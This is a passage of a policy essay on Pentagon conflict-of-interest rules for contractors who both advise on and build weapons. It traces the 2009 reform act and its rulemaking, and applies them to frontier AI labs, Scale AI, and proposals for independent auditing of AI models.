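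Some ethics law still applies. The prototype statute treats these agreements as procurements under the Procurement Integrity Act, which restricts leaks of bid information and restricts job offers to officials handling an award. That act covers the conduct of individuals and the handling of secrets, but it doesn't stop a company from advising on something it hopes to sell.

Enforcement is weaker too. When a company protests the award of an other transaction agreement, GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use that type of agreement. A rival lab that suspected biased advice would therefore have trouble getting GAO to examine it.

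A successful prototype can also lead to a production award without a new competition, provided that the Pentagon competed the original agreement. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, the Pentagon also announced a sole-source contract with Booz Allen Hamilton, worth up to $96 million, to install wireless networks for civilian mariners, and cited this exception for follow-on production as the legal basis. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so it could qualify for the exception too. A lab could then help the Pentagon decide where AI is useful, build the prototype and sell the finished system without a second competition.

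If the follow-on deal were an ordinary contract, the FAR would apply, and a contracting officer would have to consider conflicts then. But the automatic bar depends on a clause in the earlier advisory agreement.

The legal form of the May 2026 agreements is unknown. If they are ordinary contracts, the general FAR conflict-of-interest rules apply to them, but section 209.571 would apply only if the work supported a major program or one expected to become major.

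### Whether the labs are advising or selling

Even if a lab's agreement passed the tests of size and legal form, an official would have to decide whether the work was SETA. The published descriptions suggest a mixture of advice and prototyping. Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to identify where frontier AI could "deliver the most impact" and then build prototypes. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that its pilot was meant to "scope" possible applications and prototype them.

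Identifying where AI would help is close to deriving requirements and assessing technologies, both of which the Pentagon lists as SETA activities. It also gives a lab much the same opportunity that Calder had with its seekers. A company that makes language models will probably notice problems that language models can solve, and it may in good faith underrate a cheaper solution it doesn't sell.

However, SETA excludes design and development work by development contractors. A lab that studies possible uses in order to design its own prototype is arguably doing the first stage of development, so the exclusion probably covers most of the work the labs have described. The exclusion fits less well if a lab advises on where the whole department should use AI, because that advice could shape purchases well beyond the lab's own prototype.

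Other tasks are easier to classify:

- Placing engineers with military units to help staff use OpenAI's system is customer support, as long as the engineers don't start drafting requirements for the next purchase.
- Cyber Command's $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI, which HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* describes as AI platform training, also looks like support for a product.
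- Forecasting how adversaries might misuse AI, which Anthropic also offered to help with, is advice, but it counts as SETA only if it supports a purchase.

Some of what the labs supply isn't part of a weapon. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The bar applies to the development or production of a weapon system, so someone who advised on a general office tool could later supply that tool.

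OpenAI (2025) said its work could include streamlining how the Pentagon looks at "program and acquisition data", which is harder to classify than OpenAI's other tasks. Supplying software for this is a sale, but if officials used the software to compare bids from AI companies, OpenAI's model would influence decisions about OpenAI's rivals. The SETA definition covers activities a contractor performs, and it is unclear whether it would cover analysis by a model the contractor has sold.

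The agreements also raise the problem of unequal access to information. All four 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data, according to Biddle. A lab could learn what the Pentagon needs, and how well AI performs on military tasks, before companies without an agreement do. The adviser bar does little to prevent this. The FAR's general rules on access to information would be more useful, but they don't govern these agreements either.

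The bar could still apply to a lab in a more conventional purchase. The Navy might hire a lab under an ordinary contract to write specifications for the target-recognition software on Calder's missile. If the missile was a major program, that contract would have to include the bar, and the lab could not then win a major subcontract to supply the software unless an exception applied.

### Early programs and the move to portfolios

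The bar also covers programs that might become major, but only during two early phases before Milestone B. The Department of War's 2026 text still calls these the "Materiel Solution Analysis or Technology Development Phases", although the Pentagon had renamed the second phase more than a decade earlier.

The fiscal 2026 act makes the definition harder to apply. To help speed up purchasing, it created portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee groups of related programs. The new text of section 209.571, which took effect two months after the act became law, doesn't mention portfolios.

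This changes little for an established major program, because coverage depends on cost or designation, regardless of who manages the program. Coverage of early work is less certain. A traditional missile program moves through recognizable phases, so a contracting officer can usually tell whether it has reached Milestone B. A portfolio executive might fund several small AI experiments, drop most of them and expand the one that works. The plain wording of the rule would not bar a company that advised on the successful experiment at the start unless someone had placed that experiment in a pre-Milestone B phase and identified it as potentially major.

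It is also unclear how the bar would apply to a company that advises a whole portfolio. If its contract covers five major programs, the company should be barred from building weapons under any of them. That would shut a firm that also builds weapons out of a lot of work, and might push portfolio executives toward firms that only advise. But if the contract is for general advice to the portfolio, the company could argue that it isn't providing SETA for any particular program. The Pentagon could settle this by replacing the old phase names with a test based on expected spending, or by saying when a portfolio counts as a program.

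### Scale AI as tester and builder

The labs mostly build AI, so the clearest example of the conflict comes from a company the Pentagon hired to test it. Scale AI became known for preparing and labeling data used to train AI models. In February 2024 the CDAO gave it a one-year contract to develop ways to test and evaluate large language models for military use. Scale was to create sets of test questions with help from Pentagon staff and measure how well models answered them, so that officials could judge new models as they appeared.

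Developing test requirements and evaluating test data are both SETA activities when they support a purchase. Scale was already selling military AI. In 2023 it launched Donovan, a platform that let staff use language models to search and analyze military information. In November 2024 it introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for national security work.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype system that uses AI to help commanders plan operations. Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril joined as partners. In June Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake, reportedly without voting rights, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

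Within about 16 months, Scale, which had helped the Pentagon decide how to test language models, was building a military system that used them and was nearly half owned by a company that makes them. The test results could therefore affect Scale's own business, and later its largest investor's, although this doesn't show that the tests were biased.

If section 209.571 had applied, the 2024 contract would have had to bar Scale and its affiliates from developing or producing a weapon system under the program Scale was advising on, unless Scale had obtained an exception before the award.

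Whether the bar would have kept Scale out of Thunderforge depends on what counts as the program. Different Pentagon offices ran Thunderforge and the testing project, and the tests were for language models in general. Scale could have argued that Thunderforge was a separate program, and it would probably have been right. The bar would have covered Thunderforge if the Pentagon had run a single large program to buy language models for military planning, with Scale writing its tests.

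The rule is harder to apply to Meta's investment, because Meta counts as an affiliate only if the investment gave it control. A non-voting 49 percent stake probably doesn't give control, so Meta could probably have supplied models to the same program. If the stake did give Meta control, the standard clause might have applied to Meta even though it invested after the one-year testing contract was due to end, because the clause has no end date.

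The general FAR rules would have suited this part of the problem better, because they let a contracting officer consider whether a financial interest could impair a company's judgment without first deciding who controls the company. But the officer might then accept safeguards such as separate staff, or having someone else score Meta's models.

### Conflict terms the Pentagon could still negotiate

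The Pentagon can put conflict terms into an other transaction agreement even though the DFARS doesn't require them. It could most simply copy the standard clause and bar a lab from supplying any system whose requirements it helped write. If that would drive the labs away, the agreement could instead bar them only from receiving the follow-on production award without competition. The Pentagon could also have its own staff score any test that includes the lab's model, restrict what the lab does with data about its rivals, and require it to report new investors and large customers. A reporting duty would have been useful in Scale's case, because the investor acquired its stake after the testing work began.

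The labs would have to agree, and they do negotiate over terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in one released document that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), argues that contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations.

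The terms OpenAI has publicized mostly cover how the military may use its models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), for example, describes added limits on domestic surveillance. No published agreement between the Pentagon and a frontier lab is known to restrict the lab from building what it advises on. That is weak evidence that no such term exists, because the released agreements are heavily redacted. For instance, the Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of its February amendment with OpenAI.

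## The case for barring advisers from building

Supporters of strict separation think a company with a weapon to sell should not advise the Pentagon on what to buy, however good its safeguards. In 2009, Congress had recent reasons to agree. The government had let contractors manage two enormous programs, with poor results, and the big weapons makers had been buying the firms that gave independent advice.

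### Contractors in charge of whole programs

The Army's Future Combat Systems was meant to be a family of crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors joined by a single network. The Army lacked the staff to manage so many parts, so it hired Boeing and its partner, the engineering firm SAIC, as lead system integrator. The two companies helped the Army refine the requirements and choose and supervise subcontractors. They first worked under an "other transaction" agreement, the legal form the Pentagon later used for OpenAI and other frontier AI labs. In 2005, after Senator John McCain objected that the agreement lacked the usual protections for taxpayers, the Army began to replace it with an ordinary contract.

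The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, according to GAO, and independent estimates exceeded $200 billion. According to Wifcon's *Lead System Integrators*, a collection of legislative documents, GAO told a Senate subcommittee in March 2006 that an integrator should ideally be "financially indifferent to the outcome of the program". The Army instead later decided to use Boeing for early production as well, which GAO warned would make the company harder to oversee. The Pentagon canceled the crewed vehicles in April 2009, a month before the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act became law.

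The other program was Deepwater, the Coast Guard's plan to replace its ships, aircraft and communications. In 2002 the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to manage it, and the two partners supplied much of the equipment themselves. GAO found in 2004 that the Coast Guard was not measuring whether outside suppliers got a fair chance to compete. The expected cost grew from $17 billion to $24 billion. The joint venture also lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, and their hulls buckled. The Coast Guard withdrew all eight in 2006, after spending nearly $100 million on them. In 2007 it announced that it would manage the program itself.

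Congress had already started to respond in 2006, when it barred most lead system integrators on major Pentagon systems from having a direct financial interest in the parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee explained that a company could end up "essentially evaluating itself or its competitors", according to Wifcon. But the restriction applied only to companies that managed a purchase, so it would not have covered Calder, which only gives advice.

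### Weapons makers that bought their advisers

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, directly prompted section 207. In July 2008, a Board task force reported that large prime contractors had acquired many of the systems engineering firms that used to assess programs independently. One company could therefore supply both services and products to the same program. The task force wrote that the resulting conflicts were "not inherently resolvable through firewalls or similar mitigations", a passage that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quoted to the Pentagon (POGO 2010).

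The Senate's summary of the bill cited the task force as the source of the proposal and stated that firewalls and other traditional safeguards *cannot* resolve the conflict. That is slightly stronger than the wording POGO quoted, which could leave room for an unusual safeguard that works.

POGO also cited a 2007 report by the Acquisition Advisory Panel, which had reviewed federal purchasing for Congress and the White House. The panel blamed mergers, the growth of contracted advice, and umbrella contracts, under which agencies hand out tasks to a limited pool of companies.

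None of this establishes that conflicted advice caused the overruns. GAO traced much of the trouble with Future Combat Systems to immature technology and unsettled requirements, which could have made the program fail under any manager. *Defense Procurement Reform*, a web page about the 2009 act, recounts GAO's finding that the Pentagon's 96 largest programs were $296 billion over budget and on average 22 months late. Supporters of the act liked to cite that figure, but most of those programs had no lead system integrator, so it is weak evidence about conflicts of interest. Deepwater is better evidence, because the Coast Guard relied on companies to manage the purchase of their own products and had no good way of knowing whether other companies' products would have been better.

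### How the ban shrank in Congress

Senators Carl Levin and John McCain introduced the bill in February 2009, and the text printed that month (U.S. Congress, 2009) contains the strictest version of the bar that Congress considered. It prohibited an adviser and its affiliates, without exception, from having a "direct financial interest" in developing or building the weapon "or any component thereof". Under that rule, Calder's sister company could not have sold the Navy a single seeker for the missile. The bill would also have created an Organizational Conflict of Interest Review Board inside the Pentagon, whose duties would have included advising on proposed mergers between defense contractors.

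The Senate Armed Services Committee kept this ban but added two ways around it. Aviation Week's *Modified Acquisition Reform Bill Clears Senate Armed Services* described the change as ending a total ban. Both additions are in the version that the U.S. Congress (2009) printed on April 2.

The first was for an affiliate that the company had walled off in much the way that the government requires when a foreign owner buys an American firm with access to secrets. The affiliate would need:

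- its own staff and managers, in a separate location, with limits on transfers between the businesses;
- a governing board that had to act only in the affiliate's interest, except in specified circumstances;
- complete separation of information;
- training on conflicts of interest;
- yearly audits that Pentagon staff could join.

Even a company that did all this could not use the exception for the most sensitive tasks, such as advising on which bidder should win.

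The second was a written waiver from the head of the agency. The agency head could grant one if the company's financial interest was small and did not include a prime contract or a first-tier subcontract. The agency head could also grant one if the company had engineering skills that no other source could offer, had taken steps to limit the conflict, and promised to comply with the ban by January 2011. The waiver for companies with unique skills seems designed to give them time to sell one side of the business.

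The full Senate passed nearly the same text, but the House amendment contained no ban. It gave the Panel on Contracting Integrity a year to recommend measures and the Pentagon another 180 days to write rules. It also listed four situations that the Pentagon has to address, and that list went into the final act almost unchanged.

| Version | What the adviser's group could not do | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
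| Senate bill as introduced, February 2009 | Have a direct financial interest in the weapon or any component | None |
| Senate committee and Senate-passed bills | The same | Walled-off affiliate, except for the most sensitive tasks; written waiver |
| House version | No ban | None needed |
| Final act, May 2009 | Be prime contractor or a major subcontractor | "Limited exceptions", left to the Pentagon |
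| Draft rule, April 2010 | The same as the act | A highly qualified adviser whose conflict could be adequately resolved |
| Final rule, December 2010 | The same as the act | Two findings by the head of the contracting activity; no waiver |

The final act was tougher than the House version and in most ways weaker than the Senate's. Most clearly, it dropped the Senate's ban on advisers supplying any component. The Senate-passed bill would have barred Calder's group from taking a $45 million seeker subcontract directly from the missile's prime contractor. The bill's waiver for small interests would not have applied, because it excluded first-tier subcontracts. Under the Pentagon's current thresholds, the group can take that order on a $2 billion prime contract without seeking approval.

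Congress also dropped the list of conditions for a walled-off affiliate. House and Senate negotiators wrote in an explanatory statement that they expected the Pentagon to consider such measures where mitigation was appropriate, but the statement did not require it to, and the final rule does not list any. Congress tightened other parts of the provision by removing the explicit waiver and requiring every exception to ensure that the advice came from objective and unbiased sources.

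Rutherford reports in *Conflict-of-Interest Provision In New Acquisition Law Spurs Concerns* that the new law worried some people in the defense industry and frustrated watchdogs who had wanted more.

### What the critics of the draft rule asked for

The dispute then moved to the Pentagon, which in its draft rule of April 2010 favored mitigating conflicts of interest over avoiding them. A Senate panel complained that the draft was not restrictive enough, according to Rutherford's *Senators Criticize DoD's Conflict of Interest Mitigation Plan*. In its final notice, the Department of Defense answered comments from 21 respondents without naming them, but two of them published their views.

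TASC, a systems engineering company with about 5,000 employees, wanted avoidance to be the general policy. Its chief executive, Wood Parker, would have allowed only "occasional mitigation in truly exceptional circumstances". TASC also complained that the draft made it harder for contracting officers to choose avoidance when they thought it was right. The Pentagon's notice describes almost the same complaint from an unnamed respondent, which was probably TASC.

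TASC had a stake in the outcome, because a strict rule would have kept many of its rivals out of its market. It had split from Northrop Grumman seven months earlier because of the government's concern about conflicts of interest, and it advertised itself as a "non-conflicted" adviser. Its stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but the Pentagon had reason to discount it.

POGO, which had no such business interest, supported the bar on advisers and urged the Pentagon to enforce it. It quoted Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, as saying that decisions about what to buy should be "appropriately separated from the actual buy". It also wanted the Pentagon to penalize companies that hid conflicts and to publish companies' disclosures and officials' decisions. The final rule requires neither, although a company that breaks an approved mitigation plan can lose its exception.

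The critics made three main requests, and the Department of Defense gave a different answer to each:

- **Prefer avoidance.** One respondent wanted mitigation to be a last resort. The department refused, partly because a general preference for avoidance would tie contracting officers' hands and invite protests from losing bidders.
- **Narrow the exception.** Four respondents thought the draft's exception unnecessary as well as too broad. The department kept an exception but added the finding of need.
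- **Require a finding that no other source exists.** The department left this out, and its reply did not address the idea directly.

On the second request, the critics said there were plenty of conflict-free advisers. The department replied that "many or all" of the likely candidates might have conflicts, and that those with conflicts could include the best or cheapest. Neither the department's summary of the critics' comments nor its reply included a count of conflict-free advisers.

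The Senate had passed something very like the third request a year earlier, in the waiver for companies with unique skills. Supporters could point out that the Senate had found the test workable enough to pass. But the negotiators had left it out of the final act, and the Pentagon could reasonably conclude that Congress had not required it.

### Is the argument for a flat ban sound?

A general argument for a flat ban underlies the specific complaints. Biased advice is hard to detect afterwards, and safeguards are weak because the company that profits when they are weak does much of the policing. A ban is easy to enforce, so the government should use one.

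The argument that biased advice is hard to detect is strongest for requirements. If Calder persuades the Navy to demand a missile that emits nothing, nobody builds the radar version, so no flight test can show what the Navy gave up. Even a formal investigation may not settle whether an adviser acted on a conflict of interest. In the L-3 Services case, GAO established that an adviser had been in a position to slant a competition but did not find that it had done so.

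The case for barring advisers is weaker for tests and cost estimates. If the Navy keeps the raw data from twelve missile shots, another engineer can reassess which misses should count. A cost estimate can eventually be compared with the actual cost, although an overrun usually has several possible explanations. The Pentagon could address part of the problem by keeping data and paying for second opinions. The case also assumes that a financial stake biases professional judgment, which experiments can test.

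POGO wrote that the government often relies on contractors' employees to identify conflicts of interest, including those involving their own employers. In L-3 Services, the Air Force received the plans for preventing leaks too late for them to be useful, so it was trusting the contractors for the whole period that mattered.

This is a fault in how agencies run safeguards, and they could fix some of it. The Senate's conditions for walled-off affiliates would have given Pentagon staff the right to join yearly audits. But audits take time from officials who already lack the expertise to do the advisory work themselves. Several respondents in 2010 made a related point when they asked that contracting officers be free to weigh the cost of monitoring a plan. Even if an auditor confirms that Calder's engineers never opened the sister company's files, the auditor may still not know whether they judged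 its seeker too leniently.

The best practical reason for a ban is that it is easy to enforce. An official can usually find out who owns an adviser without judging its sincerity or reading its engineers' emails. A company also knows in advance what it is giving up, which should mean fewer arguments later.

A simpler ban is easier to administer, though, and Congress and the Pentagon complicated this one. Under the bill as introduced, an official would have asked whether the adviser's group had a direct financial interest in any part of the weapon. Today the official has to decide whether the work counts as SETA, whether the subcontract is major and whether an exception applies. Each compromise that spared some company a hardship added another distinction to dispute. The ban is still probably easier to administer than a mitigation plan that needs supervision for years, but the difference is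 smaller than its supporters suggest.

A ban on building can also leave an adviser with a reason to keep the program going. POGO worried that an integrator with a stake in production would want the program to continue. An adviser that owns no factory can want that too, because its advisory contract may end if the Navy cancels the missile. The ban still helps, because it removes the adviser's reason to favor one seeker over another.

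The argument is persuasive for work such as writing requirements and helping to choose a winner, where errors are hard to check and a great deal of money depends on the result, but less so for tasks that someone else can repeat. The Senate made a similar distinction when it refused to let even walled-off affiliates do the most sensitive work, and the final act was somewhat weaker for leaving it out.

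### Calls for independent assessors of frontier AI

Some AI researchers also want people with no stake in a frontier model to assess it. They are writing about AI oversight in general, not section 207.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that third parties verify labs' claims about safety and security and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would get deep access to non-public information under secure conditions. Brundage and his colleagues think publishing more information would not be enough, because labs have good reasons to keep some details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should work even if a lab tries to deceive the auditor.

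Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be separate from the labs and protected from their influence. Their safeguards include disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want auditors to depend less on money from the companies they audit.

Related demands appear in two earlier papers. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung et al., 2023) includes independence among six conditions for useful outside scrutiny, alongside others such as access and expertise. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) draws lessons about algorithms in general from audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that calling for audits achieves little unless somebody also designs the institutions around them.

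The worry about undetectable bias also applies well to frontier AI. When a lab tests whether its own model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, the result depends on how hard the testers try, including which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. A half-hearted test may find nothing, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell it from a thorough test of a harmless model. Calder had the same sort of discretion when it decided which missile shots to count.

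The government pays a SETA adviser to help it buy from someone else, so cutting the adviser's ties to the builder removes the main financial conflict. An AI auditor, however, may work for the lab it is judging, and may need that lab's goodwill to get access to the next model. A rule copied word for word from section 207 would cover an auditor that a lab controlled, but not one that owned no part of any lab and got most of its income from one.

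## The case for keeping producers as advisers and managing the conflict

Opponents of a flat ban generally accept that a company like Calder has a conflict of interest. They think the Pentagon can stop the conflict from affecting its decisions and would lose too much expertise by turning such companies away. The Pentagon leaned toward this view in its draft rule of April 2010, where it told contracting officers to try mitigation first.

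### The April 2010 draft

Section 207 covers only major weapons programs, but the Department of Defense drafted a rule for nearly everything it buys, including individual orders under umbrella contracts and most commercial goods and services. The draft exempted only off-the-shelf products bought without modification. The department thought the general rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) were out of date. Those rules explained conflicts mainly through examples, which some contracting staff mistook for a complete list. The rules also had no standard clauses, and staff often overlooked the rules themselves.

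Under the draft, an officer who wanted to exclude a whole class of companies, such as every adviser with a factory, first had to find that nothing less restrictive would protect the government. The officer also had to record that finding in the contract file.

The draft was strict in other ways. It moved conflicts of interest from the part of the rules on contractors' qualifications to the part on improper business practices. It treated the appearance of a conflict as a harm to public trust, even if nobody gave biased advice. Bidders on contracts with a potential conflict would have had to disclose the relevant facts, describe related work from the previous five years and report any new conflict after the award.

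The Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2010), which represents trade groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the preference for mitigation but thought the rest of the draft defeated it. The draft listed three methods of mitigation. Two were allowed only for unequal access to information: the conflicted company could put up a firewall, or the government could give every bidder the information that company had seen. For biased advice, the draft listed only handing the conflicted work to another firm.

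The list was not exclusive, but CODSIA expected few contracting officers to accept a method that wasn't on it. It complained that companies would, in practice, have to "choose your major" and commit to either advising or building. Some Pentagon offices were already making companies choose, and CODSIA knew of no study of how this would affect the industry.

### What changed in December 2010

The final rule kept the bar on advisers, as the statute required, and dropped most of the rest.

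| | April 2010 draft | December 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Nearly all Pentagon purchases | Major weapons programs and potential ones |
| Preferred method | Mitigation | None stated |
| Disclosure by bidders | Relevant facts, past related work and new conflicts | A mitigation plan, if an adviser wants an exception |
| Upkeep of an approved plan | Standard clause on changes, violations and subcontractors | No such clause |
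| Estimated paperwork | 247,560 hours a year | 15,000 hours a year |

The department's main stated reason was that another team was already rewriting the FAR. Metzger (2011), in *Final DFARS OCI Rules*, also saw practical reasons. The draft would have given contracting officers much more work. Many people also expected officers to exclude conflicted companies to be safe, regardless of the draft's stated preference, and the Pentagon could then have lost its best-informed advisers on its most demanding projects. Metzger thought the draft might have split the industry into companies that advise and companies that build.

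The preference for mitigation partly survived. One sign of this, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Defense Issues Limited Final OCI Rules* (2011), was the duty to brief a senior official before rejecting a mitigation plan on the largest purchases. The FAR proposal that followed in 2011 went further and would have let agencies accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). The agencies withdrew that proposal, but it foreshadowed many of the main changes in the one they issued in January 2025.

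Both sides thought industry had won. Government Executive's *Defense scales back organizional conflict-of-interest rule* reported a "major regulatory victory" for contractors. POGO's director, Danielle Brian, called the rule "a win for the contractors" in a news story preserved as AOFS's *Pentagon Issues Conflict Of Interest Rule For Contractors*. Industry did win on the rule's scope and disclosure duties, but it did worse on whether an adviser to a major program may also build it, because the final rule has a tighter exception than the draft.

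### Expertise and competition

The main argument for keeping builders as advisers is that people who have built a system know things that other engineers don't. Calder's engineers may know that a seeker that works on a test bench tends to fail after months in a ship's damp magazine. An adviser without that experience might not think to ask for a storage test.

Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief buyer, accepted a version of this argument. POGO liked to quote his support for separating advice from buying, but he also said that officials "absolutely depend upon" the technical and engineering expertise of for-profit companies, as Rutherford reported in *Carter*. The two statements are compatible, since a for-profit company can advise without building anything. Carter also said the new law would not force every large contractor to sell its advisory business.

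The Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued that such expertise is scarce. "There is only one Skunkworks," it wrote in *Pentagon Proposes Major Changes To Rules On Contractor Conflicts of Interest*, referring to the Lockheed Martin division that designed the SR-71 spy plane. It warned that the country would lose out if helping with early research barred Lockheed from building the next stealth fighter. This is a poor example, because the exemption for developers would let Lockheed compete. A better one would be a company that had built stealth aircraft and now wanted to write the requirements for another company's aircraft.

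The Department of Defense made the broadest claim about scarcity. It warned that, without an exception, the bar might exclude "many or all" prospective advisers, which would have left major programs with hardly anyone to hire. The department gave no count to support this claim.

One respondent, objecting to the draft's moving the conflict rules to the part on improper practices, added that conflicts are a by-product of consolidation in the defense industry and routine in business. That is a good reason not to treat them as misconduct, but it does little to show that the advice can be trusted, because Calder's engineers have the same stake in infrared seekers whether their company bought the factory or built it.

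Supporters of mitigation also say that a strict bar shrinks competition. Calder's group can bid to advise on the missile or to supply a large share of it, but not both, so the Navy loses a bidder for one of the contracts. It will more often lose an adviser, because production contracts are usually worth far more. According to AOFS, Frank Kendall, Carter's deputy, said the Pentagon did not want to discourage competition "unless there's a good reason for that".

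Two respondents argued the opposite, that a preference for mitigation would reduce competition because it mainly helps large companies with many lines of business. Both sides could be right. Letting Calder bid adds a bidder today, but if large companies keep winning advisory work, the small firms that only advise may disappear, leaving the Navy with less choice in ten years.

### What a mitigation plan contains

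Suppose the Navy decided it needed Calder's advice and was willing to let the sister company compete for the seeker. Calder's mitigation plan would probably combine several measures:

- **Separate business units.** Calder would have its own managers, offices and staff, with limits on transfers to the sister company. In the strictest version, it would also have its own board.
- **An information barrier.** The sister company could not see Calder's files, and no manager would supervise people on both sides.
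- **Work for another firm.** A company with no seeker business would write the seeker requirements and score the bids.
- **Government review.** Navy engineers or a second adviser would check Calder's recommendations before the Navy acted on them.

CODSIA emphasized separation most. It wanted the Pentagon to accept the Senate bill's walled-off affiliate as a remedy for every kind of conflict. It reasoned that if this structure could protect secrets from a foreign owner, it should also be able to protect a weapons program from a domestic owner.

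The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. The structure controls what an owner can learn and what it can order its subsidiary to do. That would stop the group's executives from telling Calder to favor infrared, but Calder's engineers could still favor it out of habit or because they expect the group to reward them.

Handing the work to another firm deals with biased judgment more directly, because the people making the judgment no longer belong to the group. CODSIA complained that Calder would then be responsible for work it was not allowed to control. A subcontractor might also slant its work toward Calder, since it would depend on Calder for its fee and perhaps its next job. CODSIA dismissed that worry, but it seems fair. The Navy could solve both problems by hiring the other firm itself.

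On government review, CODSIA accused the Pentagon of assuming it was "helpless to recognize and then counter bias". But officials hire advisers because they lack the expertise, so they may approve a slanted recommendation without noticing the bias. *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) describes a recent protest in which an agency had relied on its right of final approval. The decision found that approval does not by itself reduce the risk of biased advice. The agency had also relied on the company's answers to a questionnaire, although those answers plainly conflicted with the terms of the company's order.

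A second adviser is a better check than a signature, and the FAR already accepts that check for work statements. CODSIA wanted to extend the principle by treating independent advice on a subject as enough mitigation for conflicted advice on it. But section 207 already requires independent advice on systems architecture and systems engineering, so CODSIA's proposal would have left the bar with little force on the subjects where Congress most wanted it.

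A mitigation plan also has to be updated as staff move, companies merge and new subcontractors join. The April draft had a standard clause for this, but Metzger noted that the final rule has no general duty to update a plan, disclose changes or pass the terms on to subcontractors. A careful officer can write those duties into the plan, but the rule doesn't require it. When industry got the longer rule cut back, it also lost some of the provisions that would have made mitigation more credible.

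### Why a firewall does little about biased judgment

A firewall can stop a radar company's cost figures from reaching Calder's sister company, and an auditor can check who opened which files, but Calder's judgment can be biased even if nothing leaks.

The Air Force excluded the contractor Leidos from a competition because its proposed subcontractor had a role in a related program. Leidos protested, and GAO upheld the decision. The subcontractor had offered to put a firewall around certain employees and to withdraw from giving any advice that would affect its other work. GAO called the firewall "irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and accepted the Air Force's view that the plan as a whole was not enough.

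Recusal, which means withdrawing from particular questions, works when a conflict affects a small and separate part of the job. It would be hard for Calder because the choice of seeker affects the missile's price, its test program and the range at which it can find a ship. If Calder stayed out of every question involving the seeker, it would have little left to advise on.

CODSIA replied that the parts of a company find it hard to work together even when they want to. In a footnote, it noted that it had taken an act of Congress to make the military services coordinate. Before deciding that an adviser's judgment was impaired, CODSIA wanted contracting officers to ask whether the government has other advice to balance the adviser's, whether the affiliate knows enough to see how the adviser could help it, and whether the affiliate has enough control to get that help.

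These questions are useful for detailed specifications. If the sister company's new seeker works best at a particular wavelength and Calder doesn't know it, Calder can't write that wavelength into the requirements. So it helps to block information flowing to the adviser as well as from it. But Calder can prefer infrared over radar without any inside information, and that broad choice is worth more to the group than any detail.

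CODSIA also suggested incentives for each part of a company to put its own customer first. The Navy might, for instance, ask Calder to base bonuses on the quality of its advice and not on the group's profits. That would weaken the personal motive for bias, which a firewall does not address. But the group's owners would still gain from a biased recommendation, so the plan would also need an independent board.

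### Should AI labs help assess their own models?

Similar arguments come up over frontier AI, though they concern oversight in general, not section 207. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law requiring the largest developers to write their own frameworks for assessing and reducing risks, publish them and certify that they follow them. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would work badly because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. SB 53, a California law of September 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators.

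The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outsiders a larger role. Labs that sign its safety chapter evaluate their own riskiest models and generally must also bring in independent evaluators. One exemption covers labs that have looked for a qualified outside evaluator and couldn't find one. This exemption resembles the no-other-source test that the Pentagon left out of its own exception.

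One of the three claims in the case for involving developers is that they have the knowledge. The engineers who trained a model know where it tends to fail and how to get the best performance out of it, so they can design harder tests than a stranger could. The main objection is that knowing a model well doesn't make anyone impartial about it, and that people with this knowledge can leave a lab and work for an evaluator. But Anthropic's point about speed suggests that their knowledge could soon be out of date. A retired seeker engineer might be useful to the Navy for a decade, but someone who left a lab a year ago may not know how its latest model works. This is a good argument for having current staff help design the tests, but it doesn't show that they should also decide whether the model passed.

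Another argument for keeping developers as advisers is that they can examine a model's internal workings, its training data and versions that were never released. But a lab can grant outsiders this access, or a government can require it. Congress did something similar for weapons, as CODSIA mentioned in its comments, when it let the Pentagon's support contractors see other companies' technical data if they signed nondisclosure agreements. Labs can reply that a stolen model could do more damage than a leaked drawing, and that each additional person with access makes theft more likely. Brundage and his colleagues propose secure access for auditors to limit such risks. So the disagreement is mostly about cost and security, and it gives no reason to trust a lab's judgment more than an outsider's.

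The last claim is that developers have their own reasons to find faults because they bear the consequences of failure. Defense companies made this argument about their advice to the Pentagon. CODSIA objected that the draft rule "falsely assumes that contractors will breach their contracts" whenever they would benefit. The procurement lawyer Thomas Papson told Government Executive that companies had learned to disclose conflicts early, because a competitor would otherwise raise them in a protest.

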